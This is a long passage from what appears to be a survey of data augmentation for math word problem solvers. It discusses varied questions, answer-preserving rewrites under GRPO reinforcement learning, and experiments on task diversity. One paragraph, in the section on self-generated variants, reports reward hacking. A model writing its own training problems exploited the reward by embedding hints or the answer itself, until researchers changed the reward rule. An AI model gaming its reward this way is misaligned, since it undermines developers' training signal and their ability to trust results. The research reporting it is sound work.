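The pipeline can be measured against the human-written collection. For *Unbiased Math Word Problems Benchmark for Mitigating Solving Bias*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022) took 2,907 Chinese word problems from an education website and varied their equations by combining two numbers from the scenario, or by changing the operations in part or all of the original equation. Annotators wrote a question for each equation that made sense and dropped the others. In one scenario, 892 tourists are at an attraction in the morning, 255 leave at noon and 304 arrive in the afternoon. The original question asks how many are there now, and a new one asks how many more arrived in the afternoon than left at noon.

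The finished collection has 10,264 questions. Yang and colleagues split the scenarios into training and test sets before adding the new questions. The test set has 200 scenarios and 685 questions. Zhou and colleagues trained the same solver on three versions of the 2,507 training scenarios and got the following results, in percent.

| Training questions | Accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
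| One original question per scenario | 34.9 | 29.5 |
| Several questions, generated by the pipeline | 62.7 | 42.0 |
| Several questions, written by people | 78.4 | 64.0 |

The generated questions improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as the human-written ones did, and group accuracy a little over a third as much.

These averages cover both original and new questions. Yang and colleagues also tested the 200 original questions separately, with the same type of solver. Training on the human-written questions raised accuracy on the originals from 73.0 to 75.5 percent, or from 146 to 151 correct answers. Subtracting these counts from the totals for the whole test shows that correct answers on the 485 new questions rose from 93 to 384, or from 19 to 79 percent.

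So nearly all the improvement was on the kinds of question added in the extra training. This is still useful. Most of the further questions need only one operation, and a solver that can find the number of tourists left at the end of the day but not the difference between two given numbers has learned something very narrow. Training on the new questions corrected this, even in scenarios the solver had never seen. But if the solver had come to understand scenarios better in general, it should also have improved on the original questions, and its gain there of five correct answers out of 200 could easily be chance.

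Yang and colleagues got the same improvement on the original questions without adding new ones. Solvers usually learn from a single correct equation per problem, so training penalises *b* × *a* when the stored solution is *a* × *b*. When training also accepted reordered versions, accuracy on the original questions rose from 73.0 to 75.5 percent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Math Word Problem Solvers via Solution Diversification*, extended this idea by saving varied solutions that the solver itself had found and training on those.

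### Which extra questions helped

Zhou and colleagues removed each way of making equations in turn and retrained the solver. Accuracy fell from 62.7 percent to 60.4 without the products of numbers with different units, and to 58.5 without the pieces of the original equation. It fell furthest, to 47.3, without the sums, differences and ratios of numbers with the same unit.

They explain this last drop by the large number of sensible questions that the same-unit rule produces. It is also the rule that most resembles how the test was made. Combining two numbers from the scenario was one of the three methods used to build UnbiasedMWP, and it produced 5,083 of the collection's 10,264 questions. Removing the rule therefore takes away both a lot of training data and the practice most relevant to about half the test. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because the solver never trained on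 equal numbers of questions from each source.

UnbiasedMWP could support a more direct test of transfer to new forms. A researcher could train a solver on questions about pairs of numbers and questions made by changing part of an equation, then test it only on questions made by changing the whole equation, after removing any overlap between the three kinds. Yang and colleagues trained either on the original questions alone or on all the questions, so their results do not show whether such transfer occurs. Even after training on all the questions, their solver correctly answered 85 percent of those that needed one operation, 74 percent of those that needed two, 60 percent of those that needed three and about 27 percent of those that needed more.

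### A puzzling group score

The solver trained on single questions reached a group accuracy of 29.5 percent, which is hard to explain. According to Zhou and colleagues, every scenario in UnbiasedMWP has its original question and between one and eight others, so a solver that could answer only original questions would complete no groups. This solver completed 59 of 200, although it correctly answered only 239 of the 685 questions.

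The separate score for the original questions makes the difficulty clearer. Yang and colleagues report the same 34.9 percent on the full test for a solver with the same design and training data. Their solver answered 146 original questions correctly, so its other 93 correct answers were to further questions. Each scenario has about 2.4 further questions on average, so completing 59 groups of average size would take about 143 correct answers to further questions, 50 more than the solver had. The reported score is possible only if the completed groups were much smaller than average and contained most of those 93 answers. If the errors had fallen at random, the solver would have completed only about 14 percent of groups even if each had just one further question (0.73 of originals correct × 0.19 of further questions correct).

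Perhaps some scenarios have only the original question because the annotators found no other equation that made sense. A solver completes such a group by answering that one question. If so, group accuracy on scenarios with several questions started much closer to zero, and the extra training helped more than the rise from 29.5 to 42.0 suggests. A counting error is also possible. The accuracy figures for individual questions are safer to rely on because they do not depend on how the questions are grouped.

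### DiverseMath23K

For their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the pipeline on Math23K, a collection of about 23,000 Chinese school problems with one question each. The resulting dataset, DiverseMath23K, has 38,320 training questions, up from 21,162, and a new test set of 1,728 questions. They checked and corrected every test question by hand, but only looked at a sample of the training questions.

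Training on DiverseMath23K raised accuracy from 63.6 to 68.4 percent and group accuracy from 56.9 to 60.2 percent. In an example chosen to illustrate the change, a factory has to make 3,000 parts. It makes 750 in the first 6 days and the rest in 15 days. The solver trained on Math23K and the one trained on DiverseMath23K both found the average output per day over the last 15 days, (3,000 − 750) ÷ 15. When the question asked only how many parts were left to make after the first 6 days, a step in that same calculation, the Math23K solver failed and the DiverseMath23K solver succeeded. The same happened when the question asked for the average output per day over the first 6 days.

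The same pipeline made the training questions and the first draft of the test questions, so the test mostly measures performance on forms that the solver has practised. The question about the first 6 days may be a small exception. Its equation is 750 ÷ 6, but the rules as described would multiply parts by days, so the question may come partly from the correction by hand. It is still weak evidence of a new form, because Math23K has many thousands of school problems, and such problems often ask for an average per day.

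Zhou and colleagues say that errors in the generated data hurt performance on the original questions, which the solver was built to answer, but they do not say by how much. Since overall accuracy still rose, the gain on the new questions must have been larger than the average gain of 4.8 points.

Accuracy with the questions deleted fell from 69.4 to 48.1 percent, which they took as a sign that the solver now relied more on the question. But the two figures probably come from different tests. As in the uniform example, a solver can usually match only one expected answer per scenario when the questions are deleted. If the 1,728 test questions concern the 1,000 problems in Math23K's standard test set, the highest possible score is about 58 percent, so 69.4 would be impossible. Yang and colleagues had earlier reported the same 69.4 percent for the same type of solver on the original Math23K test,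 where each scenario has one question and a score of 100 percent is possible. It would also be odd for a solver to do better without the questions (69.4 percent) than with them (63.6).

If the 48.1 percent comes from the new test, some of the fall is due to the lower ceiling. UnbiasedMWP shows how large this effect can be. Question-deletion accuracy was 55.0 percent for a solver trained and tested on the original questions and 22.5 percent for one trained and tested on the full collection. The full test had 685 questions about 200 scenarios, so no solver could have scored much above 29 percent with the questions deleted, however little attention it normally paid to them.

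### Training sets of equal size

Neither experiment compared several questions per scenario with an equal number of single-question problems. On UnbiasedMWP, the solver trained with human-written questions had 8,895 examples, and the solver trained without them had 2,507.

Math23K gives a rough idea of the effect of more data, because a solver trained on its original version sees 21,162 scenarios with one question each. Yang and colleagues found that such a solver answers 83.3 percent of the original test questions. If the solver in the second experiment did equally well on the originals, and the new test includes all 1,000 of them, then it answered about 37 percent of the added questions. That is higher than the 19 percent on UnbiasedMWP, with about eight times as many training scenarios, but still far below its score on the originals. The comparison is crude because the figures come from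 two papers and two different tests, but it suggests that more scenarios with one question each would not have closed the gap on related questions.

*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) included the missing control in a reading-comprehension experiment. The researchers started with yes-or-no questions about short passages and paid people to change a few words in each question, preferably so that the answer flipped. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on different sets of these questions. In one comparison, every set had about 3,700 questions, which came either from 3,700 separate originals or from as few as 951 originals with up to three altered versions each. The choice of set made no difference on two of the three tests. In another comparison, they kept the number of originals at 1,000 and added altered versions until there were 4,000 questions in total.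 Accuracy rose steadily as the set grew.

On this evidence, a related question is about as useful for training as an unrelated one, but it costs less to produce. Khashabi and colleagues paid about 20 cents for each altered question and estimated that a new one would cost 60 cents. At those prices, the budget for 1,500 new questions could instead buy 750 new questions and three altered versions of each, for a total of 3,000. They estimated that a model trained on the larger set would do about 10 percent better on a test of altered questions written by experts and about 5 percent better on questions from a different collection.

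The results were less encouraging for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on 1,700 examples and their edited versions, 8,300 in all, with training on 8,300 ordinary examples. On sentences from other kinds of text, models trained on the edited set did no better than those trained on the ordinary set, though they did beat models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited set had only about 70 percent as many distinct short word sequences as the ordinary set, because small edits repeat most of the original wording. On problems with a misleading "no" added to the second sentence, models trained on the edited set did worse than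 even those trained on the originals alone.

The type of edit also matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that models trained on one type of edit, such as adding a negation, did worse on other types than on the one they were trained on. UnbiasedMWP shows a similar pattern, with a large gain on the question forms used in training and almost none on the original questions.

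None of these experiments used word problems, and altering a yes-or-no question differs somewhat from asking a new question about the price of the shirts. Still, together they make it risky to credit the whole gain on UnbiasedMWP to comparing questions within a scenario. A fair test would train one solver on 8,895 questions from 8,895 scenarios and another on 8,895 questions from 2,507 scenarios, with the same mix of question forms. If the second solver did better, that would suggest that seeing several questions about one scenario helps beyond giving practice at those forms.

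### Solvers that look for analogous problems

Other researchers had tried to build analogy into the solver itself. *Recall and Learn* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes REAL, a solver that keeps its training problems in a searchable memory. For each new problem, REAL retrieves similar ones and takes them as input, with their equations, alongside the new text. One test problem was to find how much cement would cover the walls and floor of a swimming pool 18 metres long, 10 wide and 2 deep. Without retrieved examples, REAL produced the wrong equation. When it retrieved two other problems about cementing the inside of a pool, it adapted one of their equations and got the answer right.

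Unlike the general and the tumour, which come from different stories, the retrieved pool problems have the same story as the new one and ask for the same thing, so only the numbers differ. REAL searches by averaging numerical representations of the words in each problem, which favours shared vocabulary. Similarly, students in Holyoak and Koh's experiment recalled the X-ray solution when they read about a laser. The memory also contributed little. When each part of Math23K was used in turn as the test set, REAL solved 80.8 percent of the problems with its memory and 79.9 percent without it.

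Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures*, matched problems by their equations instead. One problem in their paper has Larry losing some of his cards to a hippopotamus. In another, Frank spends part of his earnings on mower blades and wants to know how many games he can buy with the rest. The stories have nothing in common, but both require subtracting one number from another, and Frank's then needs a division. During training, the solver sees a problem together with a positive example, whose equation contains the same structure, and a negative example, whose equation has the same size but different operations. Training then adds the penalty

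max(0, 0.2 + sim(*e*, *e*⁻) − sim(*e*, *e*⁺)),

where *e*, *e*⁺ and *e*⁻ are the solver's internal representations of the problem, the positive example and the negative example, and sim measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The penalty disappears once the positive example is closer than the negative one by at least 0.2. This method, called contrastive learning, resembles what Catrambone and Holyoak did when they asked students to compare two stories. Both make the comparison an explicit part of the training instead of hoping that it will happen unprompted.

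The effect was small when the matched problems came from a single collection. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 83.2 percent on Math23K, which is in Chinese, and from 75.1 to 76.3 percent on MathQA, which is in English. When the solver trained on both languages and its positive examples for Chinese problems were in English, its Math23K score rose from 80.5 to 83.9 percent. Chinese and English problems share almost no words, so surface resemblance probably doesn't explain this improvement. But mixing the languages had lowered the starting score from 82.4 to 80.5 percent, and the final score was 0.7 points above that of the contrastive solver trained on Chinese alone.

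Liang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) used a simpler way of matching problems in *Analogical Math Word Problems Solving with Enhanced Problem-Solution Association*. They treated two problems as analogous if their equations shared the final operation, or both the final operation and one feeding into it. They criticised REAL for retrieving problems that share a topic but need different reasoning. Their matching raised MWP-BERT's accuracy on Math23K from 84.7 to 85.3 percent. Also training the solver to tell the right equation from similar wrong ones raised it to 85.6 percent. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points on a test of 1,000 problems.

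They also report that the method helped most with long solutions, which would be good evidence that the solver had applied something it learned from easy problems to hard ones. Accuracy on equations with four operations rose from 60.6 to 78.8 percent, but only about 33 test problems were that long, so the increase amounts to six problems. The results by length are also inconsistent with the overall result, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Weighted by the number of problems of each length, they imply a gain of about 2.5 points, but the reported total rose by about one.

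### After large language models

By 2023 this work was becoming less useful in practice. The question-guided solver in *Don’t be Blind to Questions* was among the strongest of its kind. It builds its equation starting from the question alone, and it trains on versions of the question with random noise added so that it learns to rely on the question. It reached 86.8 percent on UnbiasedMWP, compared with 80.1 for MWP-BERT. On SVAMP, the collection of edited problems from Patel and colleagues, it scored 72.6 percent after training on part of that collection, while a large language model given only a few worked examples in its prompt scored 79.0. Liang and colleagues conceded that their solver could not match large language models and recommended it for its low cost.

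*Learning by Analogy: Enhancing Few-Shot Prompting for Math Word Problem Solving* (2024), which shares its main title with the 2023 study, uses a form of REAL's approach that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It adds solved problems to the prompt whose calculations have a similar structure to the new one. This reportedly helped on six collections of word problems. By then the strongest models could find the price of the shirts without retrieved examples or extra training. Extra questions were still useful to developers of smaller language models, who could now ask a larger model to write them.

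## Rewriting a question while keeping its answer

Each new question about the uniforms needed a new answer, and a program that generates answers can get them wrong. An *answer-preserving rewrite* avoids this by changing how a problem reads while keeping its original correct answer. The school can become a theatre that buys 40 costumes, and the total is still 1,000 dollars. (Augmentation with new answers, as in the MuggleMath project, has to establish every answer afresh.)

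Rewriting a question while keeping its answer suits reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because this training needs only a question and its final answer. Fine-tuning would also need a worked solution that fits the new text, so someone would have to write a new one.

### How GRPO uses the answer

The usual method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works in four steps.

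1. The model makes several attempts at the same question, usually eight in the experiments below.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it does not. (DeepSeek's first version used a second trained model to score the attempts.)
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
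4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive result more probable and the text of attempts with a negative result less probable, up to a limit on how much one update can change.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the uniform problem give the correct answer, 1,000. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many attempts per question because an attempt's score depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

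A question is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Rewriting an easy problem to make it harder can bring it back into that range. The greater danger is that a rewrite accidentally changes the correct answer, because the program will keep rewarding the old one.

### MetaMath

Later work on rewriting builds on *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which used ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded training problems from GSM8K and MATH and wrote a solution to each new version. Yu and colleagues kept a rewording only if its solution reached the original answer.

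Most of the rewordings that this filter removed were probably sound, and were rejected only because GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to solve them. The model reached the expected answer for 76 percent of the rewordings and only 81 percent of the original questions. Like the MWP-BERT filter, this filter favoured problems that an existing model could already solve.

Yu and colleagues also wrote backward questions, which hide one number in the original question and state the original answer. The uniform problem would become "Shirts cost *x* dollars and pants 10 dollars, and 40 uniforms cost 1,000 dollars. What is *x*?" The answer changes from 1,000 to 15, which nobody has to work out because it appeared in the original question.

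They tested the different kinds of data on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model. After fine-tuning on the original GSM8K training set, it solved 41.6 percent of the test problems. With 80,000 rewordings it solved 59.7 percent, and with 80,000 extra solutions to the unaltered questions it solved 59.6 percent, so rewording the questions helped about as much as adding solutions. Using both raised the score to 60.6 percent, and adding 80,000 backward questions raised it to 64.4 percent.

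A second comparison controlled the amount of data more closely. Yu and colleagues started with the 80,000 extra solutions and added 20,000 examples of a single kind in each run. Adding more solutions raised accuracy by 0.1 points, rewordings by 0.4, and backward questions by 2.3 or 2.6, depending on how they were phrased. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, only the gains from backward questions are large enough to be worth discussing. These gains fit the expectation that the kind of variety matters more than the amount.

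### MathForge

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, looked for rewrites that would make problems harder without changing their answers. For their system, MathForge, they had OpenAI's o3 rewrite each of 7,500 MATH training problems in three ways. The 22,500 rewrites cost about $184, or less than a cent each.

In one of the original problems, Berengere and Emily want to buy a cake in Paris for 6 euros. Emily has a five-dollar bill, and a euro is worth 1.25 dollars. The question is how much Berengere must contribute. Emily's money is worth 4 euros, so the answer is 2 euros. The three rewrites change the problem as follows.

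- **An added story.** Berengere becomes a culinary historian and Emily an anthropology student, and they visit a famous pastry shop in Montmartre. None of the new details affects the calculation.
- **An invented term.** The problem defines a "euro-gap" as the difference between the price of an item and the money already available, then asks for the euro-gap.
- **A nested sub-problem.** The exchange rate is no longer in the text. The solver must find two positive whole numbers whose sum is 9 and whose squares add up to 41, and divide the larger by the smaller. The numbers are 5 and 4, which gives 1.25 again.

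The added story makes the model pick out the relevant facts, much as GSM-NoOp did, and the invented term makes it apply an unfamiliar definition. The nested sub-problem requires more, because the model has to combine the currency calculation with unrelated algebra.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 2024 mathematics model, on different versions of the data, repeating the smaller sets more often to keep the total amount of training equal. The table gives accuracy in percent. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 exams from an American mathematics competition, MATH500 is a sample of MATH test problems, and the average also covers three other benchmarks.

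| Training questions | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 26.46 | 9.17 | 74.65 | 39.90 |
| Original and MetaMath rewordings | 25.21 | 11.35 | 76.70 | 40.73 |
| Original and added stories | 25.52 | 10.73 | 77.50 | 40.95 |
| Original and invented terms | 25.52 | 11.15 | 77.75 | 41.24 |
| Original and nested sub-problems | 26.67 | 10.94 | 77.05 | 41.53 |
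| Original and all three rewrites | 24.58 | 12.60 | 79.95 | 42.17 |

More practice on the same questions does not explain the gain, since training four times as long on the original questions raised the average only from 39.79 to 39.90. The rewrites also improved three other models by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

The benefit was uneven, however. With all three rewrites, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 26.46 to 24.58. Each AIME exam has 30 problems and the model tried each one 32 times, so the drop equals 18 fewer correct attempts out of 960, or about half a problem. The rise on AIME25 equals about one problem. Both changes are too small to be good evidence by themselves. The largest gain, which accounts for nearly two-fifths of the rise in the average, was on MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the training problems. But accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems also rose, from 38.81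 to 42.67, so the improvement extended beyond MATH.

All the runs in the table used a modified form of GRPO. In the ordinary form, the total weight of a question is 2*G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *G* is the number of attempts and *p* is the share that succeed. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves once counts about two-thirds as much as one that it solves four times. Dai and colleagues changed the third step to give every question with mixed results the same total weight, then added extra weight to the harder ones. On the original questions alone, this change raised the average from 37.61 to 39.79, nearly as large a gain as the rewrites produced in the table.

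### Variety or difficulty?

Dai and colleagues argue that rewriting helps because it makes the problems harder, and some of their evidence supports this. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved 79.8 percent of the original training problems, 77.3 percent of those with added stories, 76.9 percent of those with invented terms and 72.0 percent of those with nested sub-problems. Training on the harder kinds of rewrite also produced larger gains. But there are only three kinds, the average scores after training differ by about 0.3 points from one kind to the next, and the averages have no error bars.

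The last row of the table suggests that variety helps. The set with all three rewrites gave a better result than the set with nested sub-problems alone, even though it was slightly easier on average by the same measure of difficulty (76.5 percent solved, compared with 75.9).

Plain rewording also produced more than a third of the full gain, although it was not meant to make problems harder. It might have done better with a stronger model, since GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rewordings and o3 wrote the three other kinds of rewrite. When Dai and colleagues had the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write those three kinds instead, the average score fell from 42.17 to 41.09. That drop is bigger than the gap between plain rewording and any single kind of rewrite. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of writing quality would require plain paraphrases written by o3.

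### Variants that the model writes for itself

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison, in which the model writes its own variants during training. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, while Pass@32 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems often raises Pass@1 but not Pass@32, because the model starts repeating solutions that have already earned a reward.

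Liang and colleagues found that MetaMath's rewordings slowed this loss of variety in the model's output. When they replaced the rewordings with fresh ones partway through training, variety began to increase again. They then built self-play with variational problem synthesis, a system that continually produces new problems.

1. The model attempts each original problem eight times, and the system selects the problems that it solved between one and four times.
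2. The model receives one of its own correct solutions, without the question, and writes eight problems that could have led to it.
3. It attempts each new problem eight times, and a program compares the results with the original answer.
4. GRPO trains the model on the original problems, on the new problems with mixed results, and on the task of writing problems.

In the uniforms example, the model might receive a solution that adds 15 and 10, then multiplies by 40 to get 1,000. It has to generate a situation that fits this solution. It does not receive the original question, so it cannot just swap a few words.

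At first the system rewarded any new problem that led to the original answer at least once. The model learned to exploit this by putting heavy hints, or even the answer itself, in its problems. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only problems that the model solves in one to five of eight attempts. A problem that gives away the answer now earns no reward, since all eight attempts would succeed. A problem with a different answer usually earns none either, because no attempt matches the stored answer.

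They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 32 billion weights, on about 17,000 problems. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method raised Pass@1 from 28.8 to 39.3 percent on AIME24 and from 30.0 to 40.5 percent on AIME25. Pass@32 rose from 52.5 to 70.8 percent on AIME24 and from 42.4 to 65.2 percent on AIME25. These gains are much larger than MathForge's, but the model and training data also differ.

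The control experiments help separate variety from difficulty. The figures below are averages over six competition benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| The same, extended to match the amount of practice | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra attempts at hard problems, without variants | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| Variants of easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
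| Variants of hard problems (the full method) | 27.9 | 53.1 |

Neither extra training on hard problems nor variants of easier problems raised Pass@1. Variants of hard problems raised it by 5.4 points, though longer training might account for about 2 of those. This suggests that variety helps mainly on problems the model has not yet mastered. The comparison is weakened because Liang and colleagues used AIME scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, and the two AIME exams are among the six benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, the full method's Pass@1 was 2.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary training.

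The method also seriously hurt the model's performance on tests that include answers other than whole numbers. All 17,000 training problems had whole-number answers, and every variant kept the answer of its original. On MATH500, one such test, the model scored 75.6 percent, compared with 87.0 after ordinary training and 82.6 before any training. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer raised its score to 88.6 percent. Rewriting a problem while keeping its answer preserves any bias in the original answers, and training on the variants reinforces it.

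### Training for consistent answers

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used paraphrases for the narrower purpose of making a model give the same answer however a question is worded. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase multiple-choice questions in general knowledge and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered the three versions of each question with the options in eight different orders. The benchmark keeps the questions that Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three versions.

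To measure consistency, Choi calculates a model's accuracy on each version of a question and takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The consistency score, XParaCon, is −log₂ of the average standard deviation. A score of 2 corresponds to an average deviation of 25 percentage points, and each additional point halves that deviation.

The models were fine-tuned without rewards. Each example contained a question and a paraphrase, and the model was instructed to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option was still correct. On general knowledge, Llama's average deviation fell from 22 to 16 points and its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The deviation fell from 16 to 14 points for Mistral-7B and from 14 to 13 for Qwen3-4B.

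Llama improved more partly because Choi chose questions that the original Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent. The figures for Mistral and Qwen are a better guide to the effect of the training, and they are small. Choi also did not include a comparison model trained on the same questions without the paraphrases.

Consistency is also a poor goal by itself, since a model that always chooses the same wrong option is perfectly consistent. Before training, Mistral had a better consistency score in mathematics than Llama, but it answered only 34.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 73.8 percent for Llama. After training, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell to 68.5 percent. Mistral's accuracy rose to 40.5 percent while its consistency got slightly worse, and only Qwen improved in both accuracy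 and consistency.

### Choosing a rewrite and checking the answer

Plain rewording makes sense for a model that fails when only the wording of a familiar problem changes, which strong reasoning models seldom do. If irrelevant details or new definitions cause the errors, added stories and invented terms give more direct practice. For questions that the model nearly always solves, nested sub-problems are the best of these choices because they lower its success rate the most. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve all four versions of the cake problem on every attempt, so they would learn nothing from any of them with GRPO. Such models need much harder original problems.

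If a model never solves a problem, the rewrite should make the problem easier. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) supplement the question with key steps from a known solution, without changing the answer. They then remove the steps one at a time during training, starting with the least important. With this method, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 55.5 to 62.6 percent on the same six benchmarks that Dai and colleagues used.

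None of these rewrites corrects a model that ignores the question, because the answer never changes. Correcting it requires related questions or backward questions. The answers to backward questions are already known, because each one is a value given in the original question.

Some rewrites will go wrong, whatever their purpose. The examples below show how rewriting the uniform problem can go wrong if the stored answer is still 1,000.

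| Fault in the rewrite | Correct answer | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the number of students | None | Nearly all attempts fail, so the model learns little |
| It mentions the total bill | 1,000 | All attempts succeed, so the model learns nothing |
| It asks only for the cost of the shirts | 600 | Training rewards attempts that ignore the question |
| The story says that 5 students already have uniforms | 875 | Training rewards attempts that overlook this fact |
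| It gives the price of a shirt as a solution of *x*² − 25*x* + 150 = 0 | 1,000 or 800 | Training penalises attempts that choose the other solution, 10 |

Dai and colleagues argue that broken rewrites do no harm because a model is very unlikely to reach the old answer by accident. They expect all its attempts to fail, which would give GRPO no training signal from the question. That is plausible for the first fault in the table, but not for the changed question or the overlooked fact, where a model can reach the old answer by a predictable mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on MATH-Perturb when it answered 1/12 to the altered seating problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contradicts Dai and colleagues in its title.

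The success rate during training reveals only some of these faults. Liang and colleagues' rule would reject a problem that gives away the total or one that nobody can solve. But it could accept the question about the shirts, and reward the model for writing it, if the model ignored the change in, say, three of eight attempts.

Checking the rewrites before training is safer. Dai and colleagues gave o3 a sample of 100 rewrites of each kind, alongside the originals, and asked whether the answers were the same. It judged that they were for 99 of the rewrites with added stories, 97 of those with invented terms and 97 of those with nested sub-problems. With samples of this size, a measured rate of 97 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 91 percent. o3 had written the rewrites itself, so it may have missed its own mistakes, and seeing the originals may have led it to interpret faulty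 rewrites as they were intended.

For a stricter check, a different strong model can solve each rewrite several times without seeing the original or the expected answer. If its answers agree with the stored answer, the rewrite is probably sound, although a rewrite that reveals its answer would also pass, so leaks need a separate search. If they disagree, a person should look at the problem before discarding it. Automatic rejection would repeat MetaMath's mistake and remove hard problems along with broken ones.

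## Deciding how much variety is needed and how to train on it

A fixed number of training examples can cover many kinds of problem with a few examples of each, or a few kinds with many examples of each. Large language models are poorly suited to studying this choice, because researchers seldom know what such a model was trained on. Researchers therefore also train small networks from random weights, using only artificial tasks, so they can be sure that a test problem is new.

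### String rewriting

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained networks to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. The network receives a rule and a string, and has to replace the leftmost match. For example, the rule *aa* → *bac* turns *caaba* into *cbacba*. The task looks trivial, but an ordered list of such rules can express any computation. (Applying one rule is still much easier than working through a long list without a mistake.)

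The networks had the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but only about five million weights. Every training set contained one million examples, so a set with *I* rules had 1,000,000 ÷ *I* examples of each. The test used 100,000 examples of rules absent from training.

| Rules in training | Examples of each rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | Failure |
| 300 | About 3,300 | Failure below this number |
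| 400 | 2,500 | Accuracy jumps at around this number |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Success |
| 100,000 | 10 | Success |

A network trained on 200 rules saw each one 5,000 times and still could not apply a new rule. Zhang and colleagues report that performance on new rules jumps at around 400 training rules, although elsewhere in the paper they give the minimum as 500. A cautious estimate is that the network needed between 300 and 1,000.

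A network can fit such a training set by learning a separate procedure for every rule or one procedure that takes any rule as input. Separate procedures are apparently easier to find when there are few rules. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, observed a similar division in small networks that predicted the rolls of biased dice. A network could identify which of its training dice had produced the rolls so far, or count how often each face had come up. Counting works for any die, but the networks could handle new dice only when the training set contained enough different ones. Both hypotheses about varied training may therefore be right, with networks learning familiar cases below some level of variety and the shared relation above it.

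When some strings contained no match for the rule, the correct response was to return those strings unchanged. Networks trained on few rules learned to return every string unchanged. This shortcut would score 50 percent if half the test strings had no match, so Zhang and colleagues reported results separately for strings with and without a match. Networks again needed about 400 rules to succeed on strings with a match.

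The number of rules needed also depends on how varied the training strings are. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a fuller version of the study, varied how often the target letters occurred in each training string and tested on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. With 1,000 rules, networks trained on strings with a single occurrence scored 41 percent, and those trained on a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences scored 94 percent. With 500 rules, the scores were 0 and 62 percent. Varied strings could therefore make up for some shortage of rules, but with 200 rules even the networks trained on the mixture scored zero.

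Some kinds of variety among the rules helped very little. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on rules that contained only repeated letters (such as *aaabbb* → *bbbccc*), only repeated patterns (*abcabc*) or only mirrored patterns (*abccba*), then tested them on similar rules with less repetition. These networks scored zero, however many rules they had seen. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help either. Networks trained on all three types became accurate on less repetitive rules, and even on rules with no pattern, when the training set contained 5,000 rules, but they failed when it contained 500.

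This is probably more useful than the figure of 400 for someone writing word problems. A thousand problems in which a school buys two garments are like a thousand rules with repeated letters. The result for the mixture is more encouraging, since a network trained on three narrow types together learned to apply rules that belonged to none of them.

Real datasets also contain far more examples of some kinds than of others. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, accuracy fell steeply for networks trained on 1,000 rules but barely changed for those trained on 10,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network learns little from a rule that makes up less than 0.1 percent of the data. That cannot fully explain the drop, because networks succeeded with 100,000 equally common rules, each making up only 0.001 percent. Perhaps the common rules lower accuracy because they appear often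 enough for the network to learn a separate procedure for each.

### Which tasks to add

The total number of training examples was fixed, so each added rule left fewer examples of the others. Networks with 200 rules may therefore have failed because 200 is too few, or because seeing each rule 5,000 times encouraged them to memorise it. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, point out that no experiment can change the number of tasks while keeping both total training and practice per task constant. They mostly kept the total constant, at about 1.28 million examples, and added one run with more practice.

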